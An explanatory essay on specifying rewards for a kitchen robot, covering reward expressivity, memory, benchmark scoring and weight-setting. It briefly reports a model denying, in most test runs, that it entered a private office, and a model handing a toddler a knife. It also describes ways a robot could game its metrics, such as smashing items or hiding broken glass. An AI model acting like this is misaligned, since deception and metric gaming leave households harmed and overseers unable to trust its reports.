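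Their main example has two states and two actions. The agent can take either action in the first state but must take the other one in the second. This could be a kitchen robot that washes a meat board and then a vegetable board every evening, with a red sponge and a blue sponge. To avoid spreading germs, the household wants a different sponge for each board and doesn't care which goes with which. The state is the board in front of the robot. The rewards for using red and blue are a and b on the meat board, and c and d on the vegetable board.

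| Sponge for meat board | Sponge for vegetable board | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + d |
| blue | red | yes | b + c |
| red | red | no | a + c |
| blue | blue | no | b + d |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The right sponge for the second board depends on the first, and a reward based on only one board at a time can't take this into account. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition.

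Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A robot that should wipe a table with parallel strokes has this problem if its state is only the position of the cloth. In another of their examples, which is less worrying, Alice distinguishes between two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, such as how a robot would treat a dog in a house without one. Both policies produce the same behavior, so a designer loses little by ignoring the difference.

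They also wrote an algorithm that decides whether a reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each policy on the list and each acceptable policy, calculate how often it is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The expected return of a policy is its visits multiplied by the rewards, which is a linear expression.
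4. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every policy on the list to fall short of them by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, using linear programming, a standard method for such problems. If ε is above 0, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

For the boards, step 4 requires a + d = b + c, with a + c and b + d each at least ε lower. Adding the two inequalities gives 2ε ≤ 0, which is impossible, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, but only if the rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard if Alice must choose rewards from a finite set of values, so no known method handles all large cases efficiently.

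They tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for small environments with four states and three actions. Under almost every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem affects household tasks, but the failures do occur outside puzzles like the two boards.

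Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A manufacturer whose robot works in many kitchens may therefore need different rewards for different kitchens.

Nobody could run the algorithm on a real kitchen, because it needs the exact probability of every result of every action. But running it on a small model of one part of the job can be a useful check. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using it to find out whether the state description leaves out something the task needs.

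### Giving the robot a memory

The sponge problem disappears if the state records which sponge the robot used on the first board. The designer can then give -1 for using the same sponge twice and 0 otherwise. The goal stays the same, but the latest step now contains enough information to tell whether the robot met it.

Sharing the robot's time fairly works the same way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) argues that fairness between several people inherently depends on history, and that memory can often turn a fairness problem into an ordinary one. Suppose the evening has four slots, each given to Ann or Ben, and the state includes d, the number of slots Ann has had minus the number Ben has had. The reward for each slot is the absolute value of d before the slot minus its absolute value afterwards, so the robot gains 1 for reducing the imbalance and loses 1 for increasing it.

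| Order of help | d after each slot | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben | 1, 2, 1, 0 | -1, -1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben | 1, 0, 1, 0 | -1, +1, -1, +1 | 0 |
| Ann, Ann, Ann, Ben | 1, 2, 3, 2 | -1, -1, -1, +1 | -2 |

Without discounting, the return is minus the final imbalance, the value that broke the fifth condition. The household's wishes are the same, but the condition now holds because each step records the imbalance.

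The designer still has to ask when the household wants things to be fair. The first two rows have the same return, although Ben waits longer in the first. If the residents want fairness at every moment, not just by bedtime, the reward can be minus the size of d after each slot. The returns are then -4, -2 and -8, so taking turns has the highest return.

For goals with stages, the memory can be a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which each event moves the robot to another stage and may earn a reward. Clearing the table moves the robot from "start" to "cleared", and wiping counts only after that. *LANTERN* (2026) uses this kind of construction. The learner treats each pair of situation and stage as one state, so standard algorithms still work. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each event, so it poorly suits residents whose ratings vary from day to day. *Reinforcement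 Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to noisy rewards.

However, remembering every slot gives the robot much more to learn. With four residents and one slot an evening, there are 5,456 possible tallies after 30 evenings and about 8.2 million after a year, and the robot has to learn what to do in every situation for each tally. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) notes that the number of states grows without limit under perfect memory, and proposes giving older events less weight. If each day's tally keeps nine tenths of the previous day's, no resident's total can exceed 10 slots. But a resident the robot neglected in January then has almost no claim left by June, and the household should decide whether it agrees with that.

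### One number or several

Some critics object to the single number itself, with or without memory. The dispute intensified over *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which argues that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and his colleagues, who include Sutton, keep this claim separate from Sutton's hypothesis, but they also hold that one reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through an occasional human inspection. To do well, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go and persuade small children to make less mess. They suggest that people supply the reward as feedback when nobody can define the goal beforehand.

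Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose the robot has three policies, scored from 0 to 10:

| Policy | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub hard | 10 | 0 |
| Barely move | 0 | 10 |
| Clean gently | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 - w, the first two policies score 10w and 10(1 - w), and gentle cleaning scores 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights make gentle cleaning the top-scoring policy, even if it is the only one the household would accept.

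The example rules out weighted sums, but a single number still works if the designer keeps both totals in memory and, at the end of the evening, gives a reward equal to the lower of the two. The policies then earn 0, 0 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which balance hunger, thirst and pain and shift their priorities as their condition changes. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticize the reward hypothesis in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they concede that having many drives does not refute it. A fixed formula can merge the drives into one number, and if their importance depends on the circumstances, the state can include those circumstances.

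Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case when they discuss using and correcting a robot. If a baby arrives and quiet suddenly matters more, a robot that has learned about cleanliness and quiet separately can adjust almost at once, while one that has only seen their sum has no basis for adjusting. Separate rewards also help to explain a decision, because the robot can report which trade-off it made. And a robot that is unsure how to weigh its objectives in a new situation can ask someone or shut down. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. These benefits are compatible with the reward hypothesis, which concerns only what a reward can express.

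The deeper disagreement is about completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing a reward function rules out values that can't be compared. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Similarly, there may be no common scale for comparing the value of a walk on the beach with that of a breakfast.

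A defender of the single number can point out that the robot has to act regardless. If the grandmother's bowl and a stack of pans are both sliding off the counter, it will save one or the other, so its policy ranks them even if the household never has. But choosing in one emergency doesn't require a general exchange rate. Suppose the designer makes a clean evening worth +1 and a broken bowl -30, simply because some number has to go there. The robot will then clean whenever the risk to the bowl is below one in thirty. At a risk of 3% an evening, the bowl would probably be broken within a month, although nobody in the household ever agreed to that exchange rate.

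Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask only that people know what the reward hypothesis excludes, not that they give it up. A sensible compromise for the kitchen robot is to train on one number but record its parts separately, and to let a person handle any comparison the household can't make. In this case, the robot could refuse to touch the bowl.

### Constraints, priorities and logic

A designer can also state the goal in some other form. The most common is a constraint, which asks for as much reward as possible while some other quantity stays within a limit on average. Suppose the household accepts at most 0.1 broken glasses an evening:

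| Policy | Cleanliness | Average glasses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

Slow is better than fast because fast exceeds the limit. If each is mixed half and half with staying off, the fast mixture averages 5 for cleanliness and 0.1 glasses, while the slow mixture averages 2 and 0.05. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the fast one is better. Mixing both policies with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues found that constraints can cause this violation.

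The best policy under this constraint is to toss a coin each evening to decide whether to clean fast or do nothing. As Hamidi and Deacon point out, a single reward always has a best policy that needs no randomness. The closest single reward sets a penalty of 50 per glass, which makes fast cleaning and staying off equally good but does not make alternating better than either one. If a household finds the coin toss absurd, as many would, the designer learns that a limit on the average was not quite what the household meant.

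A strict priority suits goals that violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences with one infinitely bad outcome, such as the house fire. If the other conditions hold, a pair of numbers can represent these preferences. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. The paper proves that if future values are discounted, there is a policy without randomness that is best from every starting point. Single rewards also have this property, which goals expressed as constraints can lack.

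The drawback of a strict priority is that the slightest gain in safety outweighs any amount of cleaning. If moving adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a fire, the robot never leaves its charger. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be rare in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For instance, with a finite number of deterministic policies, a large enough penalty for fire gives the same best policy as a strict priority.

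In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating a goal and checked, for every pair, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. One of these, linear temporal logic, builds statements from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can state that the hob is never on while the kitchen is empty. If a robot has even a tiny chance of breaking this rule at each step, it will almost certainly break it in an endless run, so the probability of success drops from 1 to 0, while a discounted reward would barely change. But each run either satisfies the statement or doesn't, so the logic can't express that breaking one glass is better than breaking two, and two better than three.

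Several rewards can express more than a single reward, depending on when the designer combines them. Suppose a household wants both cleanliness and quiet, and the robot tosses a coin each evening between scrubbing hard and barely moving. If the robot combines its scores each evening and then averages, the coin toss is worthless because every evening scores 0 on one of the two. If it averages first, the coin toss scores 5 on both and beats gentle cleaning. Combining after averaging can also express a threshold, such as a clean kitchen on at least 95% of evenings with no credit for doing better. Subramani and colleagues prove that no way of scoring individual runs can express every goal of this kind. However, to express everything this method allows, a designer may need a separate reward for every combination of situation, action and next situation, which comes to 100,000 rewards for 100 situations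 and 10 actions.

None of the 17 methods is best overall. Five of them, including reward machines and temporal logic, can each express something that the other four can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods efficiently in general, though they did not study this. They also assumed a fixed discount factor and policies that depend only on the current state, so a robot with memory could do better than some of their results suggest.

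For the kitchen robot, the designer can usually start with one reward and a few counts stored in memory, both of which standard algorithms can handle. Some of the hardest goals may not need a reward at all. For example, if the robot can't turn on the hob, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for starting a fire with it.

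## Turning household help into things that can be measured

Sutton and Barto contrast a well-defined game, where the designer can reward the agent for its score, with a household assistant, which has to do a complex set of tasks well to be useful. A designer can use memory, constraints and priorities to combine the things a household wants, but still needs to express those things as quantities.

The task in this section is clearing up after a dinner for four. Twenty items are on the table and counters: four plates, four glasses, eight pieces of cutlery, two pans, a dish of leftovers and the grandmother's bowl.

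### Where the kitchen differs from the chessboard

Housework has no fixed rules like those of chess, so the designer has to write them. For example, the designer has to decide whether a pan left to soak counts as cleared, and whether a plate belongs in the dishwasher or the cupboard.

What happens in a kitchen still matters after the robot finishes, whereas nothing on a chessboard matters after the final position. Somebody might make tea ten minutes later, and leftovers that stayed out too long might make someone ill the next day. The designer has to choose when to inspect the kitchen, and the reward gives the robot no incentive to prevent problems after that point unless it covers them in some other way.

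Chess has three results, so a designer can assign a value to each one. Household help can have far more. Suppose there are 20 items to tidy in an evening, and each can end up clean and put away, dirty and put away, still out, or broken. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to ask the residents about each one. The designer instead needs a few variables that summarise the evening's outcome well enough.

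People who share a home can disagree about whether it is tidy and about whether that matters, whereas two chess players want opposite results but agree on which one occurred. For example, Ann may call the counter tidy with the toaster on it while Ben does not, and even if they agree that it is untidy, only one of them may mind.

Finally, much of what matters in a kitchen is invisible to the robot, whereas everything that decides a chess game is on the board or in the record of moves. The robot's cameras can't show that the leftovers are Cem's lunch for tomorrow. In a demonstration in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026), a humanoid robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen before. It was asked to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad, but a closed carton may not show whether its contents have spoiled.

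Robots also miss things that are in plain view. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation. When they had to steer a simulated robot through it, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

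### Goals as checkable end states

*BEHAVIOR* (2021), a robotics paper, introduced BDDL, a language for stating household goals. Its predicates take one or two objects and return true or false. For example, a predicate can test whether a plate is dirty or whether it is inside the dishwasher. A goal condition combines predicates into one logical statement, and the robot succeeds if that statement is true.

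For the dinner, the condition might be that every plate is in the dishwasher, every glass in the cupboard, the leftovers in the fridge, and no pan is dirty. Many arrangements satisfy it, since it doesn't specify which plate goes in which slot. If Ann and Ben keep the pans in different places, the condition can allow either place.

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 1,000 activities. To choose them, the researchers asked 1,461 people in the United States which of about 2,000 activities they would like a robot to do, and collected 50 ratings of each on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor rated highest and games lowest. Ordinary people, not roboticists, then wrote the starting and goal conditions. This makes the benchmark a better guide to what people want than one researchers invent by themselves, but the ratings only show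 which chores people would hand over, not whether one household would accept another's definition of a clean kitchen.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, uses these definitions to compare robots in simulated homes. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines the score as the share of goal predicates that are true when the episode ends. If the dinner goal has one predicate for each of the 20 items and the robot satisfies 18, it scores 0.9 even though it hasn't completed the task. The time limit is one and a half times the average time a person needed, which gives the task a definite end that it wouldn't have in a real kitchen.

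Scores have risen quickly. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. The 2026 winner scored 0.683 and completed 48.2%, with twice as many kinds of task and a tighter time limit. These figures come from He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, who finished second in 2026. They also ran their own system 30 times on every task, and the results for four kitchen tasks show how loosely the score can track finished work:

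| Task | Average score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 0.94 | 26 of 30 |
| Clearing food from the table into the fridge | 0.71 | 14 of 30 |
| Cleaning up plates and food | 0.58 | 12 of 30 |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 of 30 |

The robot got the same average score for clearing the table and sorting vegetables, but it finished one task about half the time and the other almost never. The organisers rank robots by partial credit because it gives a smoother comparison than a plain success rate, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. A household might disagree with that choice if the robot always leaves the same unpleasant tenth of the job undone, such as washing a greasy pan.

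A single predicate gives no partial credit. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, where their robot had to attach a camera to a tripod and earned nothing for almost attaching it. A plate hanging halfway out of the dish rack would likewise count the same as one still on the table.

He and colleagues trained their robot mainly to imitate human demonstrations, so they used the score as a task metric. It could also serve as a reward at the end of each episode, or as feedback during practice. Larchenko and colleagues took the latter approach, letting GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, practice difficult tasks while it could check which goal conditions it had met. They then tested it without that information. On the 14 tasks they assigned to it, the model averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their imitation-trained policy.

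Checking the conditions is easy in these experiments because the simulator stores the exact state of every object. The robots are not allowed to use that information during evaluation, but the scoring program relies on it. In a real kitchen, the designer would need cameras, tagged dishes or a person to check each condition.

### What an end state leaves out

Suppose the robot meets all 20 conditions but knocks a pot of basil off the counter. It still scores 1, because the goal condition doesn't include the basil. The 2026 rules also include metrics for time taken, distance travelled and hand movement, but these are used only to break ties, and none of the listed metrics measures damage.

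BEHAVIOR's original measures came closer. Its *Metrics* describes two kinds of "disarrangement": how far the robot displaced things, and how many changes it made to the state of the home, such as taking an item out of a cupboard or turning on a stove. These measures would register the knocked-over basil, but they don't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. Moving an item counts as one change, so clearing all 20 items perfectly takes at least 20 changes. A robot that moves 19 of them and knocks over the basil has also made 20.

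These side effects caused problems for Larchenko and colleagues during testing. To save time, they kept each simulator running between episodes, and they noticed that opened appliances and moved furniture could carry over into the next test. They fixed this by restoring the original scene before every episode, which took about ten seconds. A real kitchen has no such reset, so if the robot leaves the fridge open, it stays open until someone closes it.

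Leaving a variable out of a reward function gives it a weight of 0. Suppose a robot putting away 20 items receives +1 for each item in place and -0.1 for each minute. If it walks around the pot of basil, it finishes in 30 minutes, for a return of 20 - 3 = 17. If it reaches across, it usually knocks the pot down but finishes in 24 minutes, for a return of 20 - 2.4 = 17.6. The robot therefore reaches across. It would do so to save even one second, however valuable the pot is, because damage to the pot doesn't change the return.

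Such shortcuts are common in housework. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks for measuring damage, deliberately includes them. Most of its tasks can be done with an easy method that risks damage or a safer one that takes more care. The robot can force a drawer, pour water near electronics or handle things close to a flame.

However, a robot can succeed more often without doing more damage. *RoboPRO* (2026) tested three robot policies in tidy and cluttered scenes. Even in tidy scenes, they sometimes struck furniture or secondary objects involved in the task. But the policy with the highest success rate in clutter also had the lowest overall collision rate. One likely reason is that policies of this type learn largely by copying people, who avoid hitting things without being told to. A policy trained only to maximise a reward that ignores collisions has no such examples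 to learn from.

A robot can also break things because it lacks skill, however well the goal is worded. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid, with a fragile dish as an extra test. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that seven of the nine broke the dish at least once, although they knew it was fragile. In the ordinary version of the task, the models put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts, so they probably lacked the skill to be careful. A penalty for breakage gives a robot a reason to learn that skill, but the designer shouldn't expect the penalty alone to prevent accidents.

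A designer who adds objects to the reward one by one, such as the basil, the lamp and the cat's bowl, could still forget something. A broader variable, such as the number of things broken anywhere in the home, covers objects that nobody thought to list. To find such variables, the designer has to know why the household cares about each object.

### Asking why

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The designer lists every objective anyone can think of for the task and asks why each one matters. The answers are usually more fundamental objectives, and the designer asks the same question about those until the remaining objectives adequately cover the original list. Shi and Knox took the idea from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, who advised people to work out what they value before they look at their options.

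A passenger in a self-driving car may want to avoid traffic and roadworks, but only to save time. If the designer rewards the car for avoiding traffic, it may take an empty road that is twice as long. Rewarding short travel times instead lets the car sit through a brief traffic jam when that is quicker.

The next step is to find at least one outcome variable for each fundamental objective. For the kitchen, the result might look like this:

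| What residents ask for | Why it matters | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher, put the pans away | They want to make breakfast without clearing up first | A kitchen that is ready to use | Items in place at the end |
| Hold glasses gently, don't stack plates high | They want to keep what they own | Undamaged belongings | Items broken |
| Start straight after dinner, don't dawdle | They want to use the room | A free kitchen | Minutes taken |
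| Don't clatter, don't rearrange the spices | They want to feel at home | Residents at ease | Complaints |

This version leaves out several of the original requests. The robot can stack plates to any height if nothing breaks, and it might find a method that no resident would have suggested.

Asking why can also settle some arguments. If Ann wants the pans washed at once and Ben wants them to soak overnight, they may both want clean pans by breakfast, and a check in the morning satisfies them both. Asking why can't settle an argument between a resident who wants a spotless kitchen and one who wants a quiet evening, because those are different fundamental objectives.

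Shi and Knox say only to stop asking why once the objectives cover the task satisfactorily. Almost any chain of whys can end in "because I want to be happy", and they give happiness as an example of something the designer can't measure directly. A practical place to stop is the last answer that is specific enough to measure.

They suggest remedies for three problems with outcome variables. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer can break it into more concrete parts, so that "a hygienic kitchen" becomes a washed chopping board and leftovers in the fridge. If a variable isn't available during training, one of its causes may be. For example, a simulator that can't show whether a resident will spend the next morning looking for the sieve can still show whether the sieve is in its drawer. If the robot can cheat on a variable, the designer can add others, chosen so that the robot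 can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the household wants.

Even a carefully chosen measure can be a poor one. Shi and Knox pair the objective of avoiding collisions with the car's peak acceleration or jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. Hard braking raises both even when it prevents a crash, while a slow scrape along a parked car barely affects them. A sensor that detects loud bangs would be a similarly flawed way to measure breakage in the kitchen, since it would register a dropped saucepan but miss a cracked bowl.

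### Removing variables that others already cover

The list of candidates is usually longer than the designer wants, because each variable takes money or effort to measure and many of them overlap. Shi and Knox reduce it with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here is a small one for the morning after the dinner:

- items out of place → minutes spent searching
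- minutes spent searching → complaints
- items broken → complaints

The designer marks the variables that the reward has to account for, which here are searching, breakages and complaints. Under the coverage rule, a selection is sufficient if every marked variable is covered. A variable is covered if the designer has selected it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. A variable without causes in the graph, such as items broken, is covered only if the designer selects it.

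Suppose the costs of measurement are 2 for items out of place, 1 for items broken, 6 for minutes spent searching and 4 for complaints. Some possible selections are:

| Selected variables | Searching covered? | Breakages covered? | Complaints covered? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, broken, complaints | yes | yes | yes | 11 |
| Out of place, broken | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Out of place, complaints | yes | no | yes | 6 |
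| Broken | no | yes | no | 1 |

Items out of place and items broken are the easiest set to measure that still covers everything. In the graph, misplaced items are the only cause of searching, so measuring them covers searching too. Complaints have two causes, searching and breakages, so the set also covers complaints.

Shi and Knox prove that a selection works exactly when every path of arrows from a variable without causes to a marked variable includes at least one selected variable, which may be at either end of the path. Finding the selection with the lowest total cost is therefore a "minimum cut" problem. Each variable is like a pipe whose width is its cost, with water entering at the variables without causes and leaving at the marked ones. The designer looks for the set of pipes with the smallest total width that would stop all the water if they were closed. Standard algorithms find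 this set in polynomial time, so the method still works on graphs much too large to check by hand.

If the designer doesn't know all the costs or causes, Shi and Knox suggest a rougher approach. The designer starts with the variables that best represent the goal. If these cost too much, the designer replaces the expensive ones with cheaper variables further up the arrows. The resulting set may not be the cheapest, because one upstream variable can sometimes replace several others, and the method may count its cost more than once.

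Complaints look unnecessary in the graph only because it lists just two of their direct causes. Noise is a third if the robot clatters pans at ten at night. The designer can buy a noise meter, but residents may also object to the smell of bleach, a wet floor or something nobody has thought of. The designer can allow for this by adding a variable called "anything else", with an arrow to complaints. Nobody can measure it, so the only way to block its path is to select complaints. The lowest-cost selection is then items out of place, items broken and complaints, at a cost of 7, and the designer no longer needs the noise meter.

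A second difficulty arises when one cause pulls two outcomes in opposite directions. The speed of the robot's arm affects both the time taken and the number of breakages. If it is their only cause in the graph, selecting speed alone covers both. But suppose the robot has three settings:

| Arm speed | Minutes taken | Average items broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.6 |

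Most households would choose speed 2. A reward that adds speed multiplied by a weight can never score it above both other speeds, since a positive weight favours 3, a negative weight favours 1, and a weight of 0 makes all three equal. Shi and Knox allow for curved relationships inside a variable, so the designer could reward closeness to speed 2. But the designer would then be prescribing how to do the job, which asking why was meant to avoid. A better robot that could work safely at speed 3 would also earn no extra reward for doing so. Keeping minutes and breakages as separate variables is safer, even if the graph marks them as redundant.

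Shi and Knox prove that their selection method finds the minimum-cost cover, but they don't report an experiment in which people used the procedure. The third step sets weights by asking people to compare invented outcomes, and it can include only the variables that remain after the first two steps.

### Four variables for twenty items

For the dinner, the designer can keep the four variables found by asking why. The number of minutes taken is very easy to measure. The other three were selected using the enlarged graph, except that the designer now counts items in place instead of items out of place.

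| Outcome variable | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items in place at the end, from 0 to 20 | A resident or a fixed camera checks a list at bedtime | Dirty plates in the cupboard, and whether the item left out is a teaspoon or the leftovers |
| Items broken | A resident counts breakages anywhere in the home, not only among the 20 | Chips and scratches, near misses, and the difference between a jam jar and the grandmother's bowl |
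| Minutes taken | A clock runs from the first item to the last | Whether anyone wanted the kitchen at that time, and how much noise the robot made |
| Complaints | Residents press a button or leave a note | Guests who are too polite to complain, and harm that nobody notices or that appears weeks later |

A broken glass can't be in its place, so one accident affects the first two variables. The designer can keep broken items in the total and allow for this overlap when choosing the penalty for a breakage. Leaving broken items out of the total would avoid the overlap, but a robot that had put away 18 items and couldn't manage the last two could then raise its result from 18 out of 20 to 18 out of 18 by smashing them.

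A robot should also not be the only source for counts of its own breakages or of complaints about it. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the model Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 runs that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Of the four measures, only complaints can reveal a problem the designer never thought of, such as the smell of bleach. But a robot can easily reduce complaints by hiding problems instead of fixing them. If it hides a broken glass at the bottom of the bin, it may avoid a complaint that evening, but a resident's weekly count of the glasses would still be one short.

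## Setting the weights and the time horizon

In chess, the designer had little to decide beyond the value of a draw. The kitchen has four outcome variables in different units, so the designer has to decide, for example, how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one broken glass. Knox advises designers to try stubbornly to make a weighted sum work before turning to anything more complicated. Leaving complaints aside for the moment, a designer might start with

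return = items in place - 5 × items broken - 0.02 × minutes taken

If the robot puts away all 20 items in an hour and breaks nothing, the return is 20 - 1.2 = 18.8.

### What the weights imply

Dividing one weight by another gives the exchange rate between them. Here, one broken item counts as much as 250 minutes of waiting or five items left out. An item in its place is worth 50 minutes, so the robot would spend three quarters of an hour getting a single teaspoon into the drawer, which the designer probably didn't intend when choosing 0.02.

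Suppose the robot also has a fast mode, which saves 30 minutes an evening but breaks, on average, one more item every ten evenings. Each evening, the fast mode gains 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 and loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot will use it. To reverse this, the designer has to raise the penalty for a broken item above 6 or lower the penalty per minute below about 0.017.

This calculation assumes that the extra broken objects, like the pot of basil, are not among the 20 items. A broken plate from the table also counts as an item out of place, so its total penalty is 6. If the extra breakages are all of this kind, the two modes tie, and any breakage penalty above 5 makes the careful mode better.

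Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every variable in money, so the designer can add them up without weights. If one point is a dollar, the weights for the kitchen are equivalent to prices of $5 for a broken item, $1.20 for an hour's use of the kitchen and $1 for a teaspoon in the drawer. Residents can judge those prices more easily than a weight of 0.02. Governments do this even for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes it worth $11.60 to reduce one person's risk of dying by one in a million. Market prices don't help with the grandmother's bowl, because nobody can replace it.

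A weighted sum also gives every item the same value, from the first to the last. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same progress on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Similarly, a robot that puts away ten items every evening earns as much for tidiness as one that puts away all 20 every other evening. If the household cares about a completely clear kitchen, the designer can add a variable that is 1 when all 20 items are in place and 0 otherwise, and the total will still be a weighted sum.

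### Two checks before training

Knox describes two ways of testing weights without training a robot. One is to find two trajectories that everyone ranks the same way and check whether their returns give the same ranking. For the kitchen, the designer could compare a robot that stays on its charger all evening with one that clears the table in an hour but breaks three jars on the counter. Staying on the charger returns 0, and clearing the table returns 20 - 15 - 1.2 = 3.8. Most people would rather clear the table themselves than lose three jars, so the weights rank the two evenings wrongly. The penalty for each broken item would have to exceed 18.8 / 3, or about 6.3, to reverse the ranking.

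The other check uses gambles. The designer compares a sure option, usually doing nothing, with a risky one that can turn out better or worse, and works out the indifference point, which is the chance of success at which both options have the same expected reward. For the car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash, that point is a 50/60, or 83%, chance of arriving, so it would set off with nearly a one-in-six chance of crashing.

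Lowering the crash value below -90 rules out a trip with a 10% chance of crashing, but not a slightly safer one. If people accept a crash risk of at most q, the crash has to be worth

-10 × (1 - q) / q

This gives -90 for one in ten, -9,990 for one in a thousand and -9,999,990 for one in a million.

Knox warns that some learning algorithms clip rewards this large, replacing them with a fixed maximum or minimum value. With limits of -1 and +1, a crash penalty of -1,000,000 becomes -1, the same size as the +1 for arriving.

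In the kitchen example, the bad outcome could be that the robot knocks over a shelf halfway through and breaks 12 glasses. The return for that evening is 10 - 60 - 0.6 = -50.6, compared with 18.8 for a good evening and 0 for staying on the charger. Starting work and staying on the charger have equal expected returns when the chance of a good evening is 73%, so the robot would start work even with a 27% chance of knocking over the shelf. A household that accepts a one-in-twenty chance, which is already generous, needs a penalty of about 31 per glass instead of 5.

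But a penalty of 31 would also apply to single jars, and the robot would spend up to 26 hours avoiding one breakage. Changing the weights doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that losing 12 glasses at once is worse than losing one glass on 12 separate evenings, because nobody has anything to drink from and the floor is covered in shards. The designer can add an outcome variable for large accidents or keep the robot away from the shelf.

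### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues applied both checks to research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one paper, which left nine to test.

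Seven of the nine failed the first check because they ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked. The table shows the two that passed and two that failed. The last column gives the distance per collision at which driving and staying parked are equally good.

| Driving task | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Arrive | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a crowd | -120 | -515.7 | -31.4 | 1.02 km |
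| Crossing an intersection | -1 | -10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Roundabout | -50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | none, crashing beats parking |
| Driving through a town | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, crashing beats parking |

The failures come from rewarding movement at every step and penalising crashes too lightly. In the town, the car received a reward of 1 for every metre of progress. The penalty was 0.00002 for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane completely, so a crash after 500 metres barely affected the return. At the roundabout, the penalty for a collision was 10, and a car travelling at the best speed gained that much reward in about two tenths of a second.

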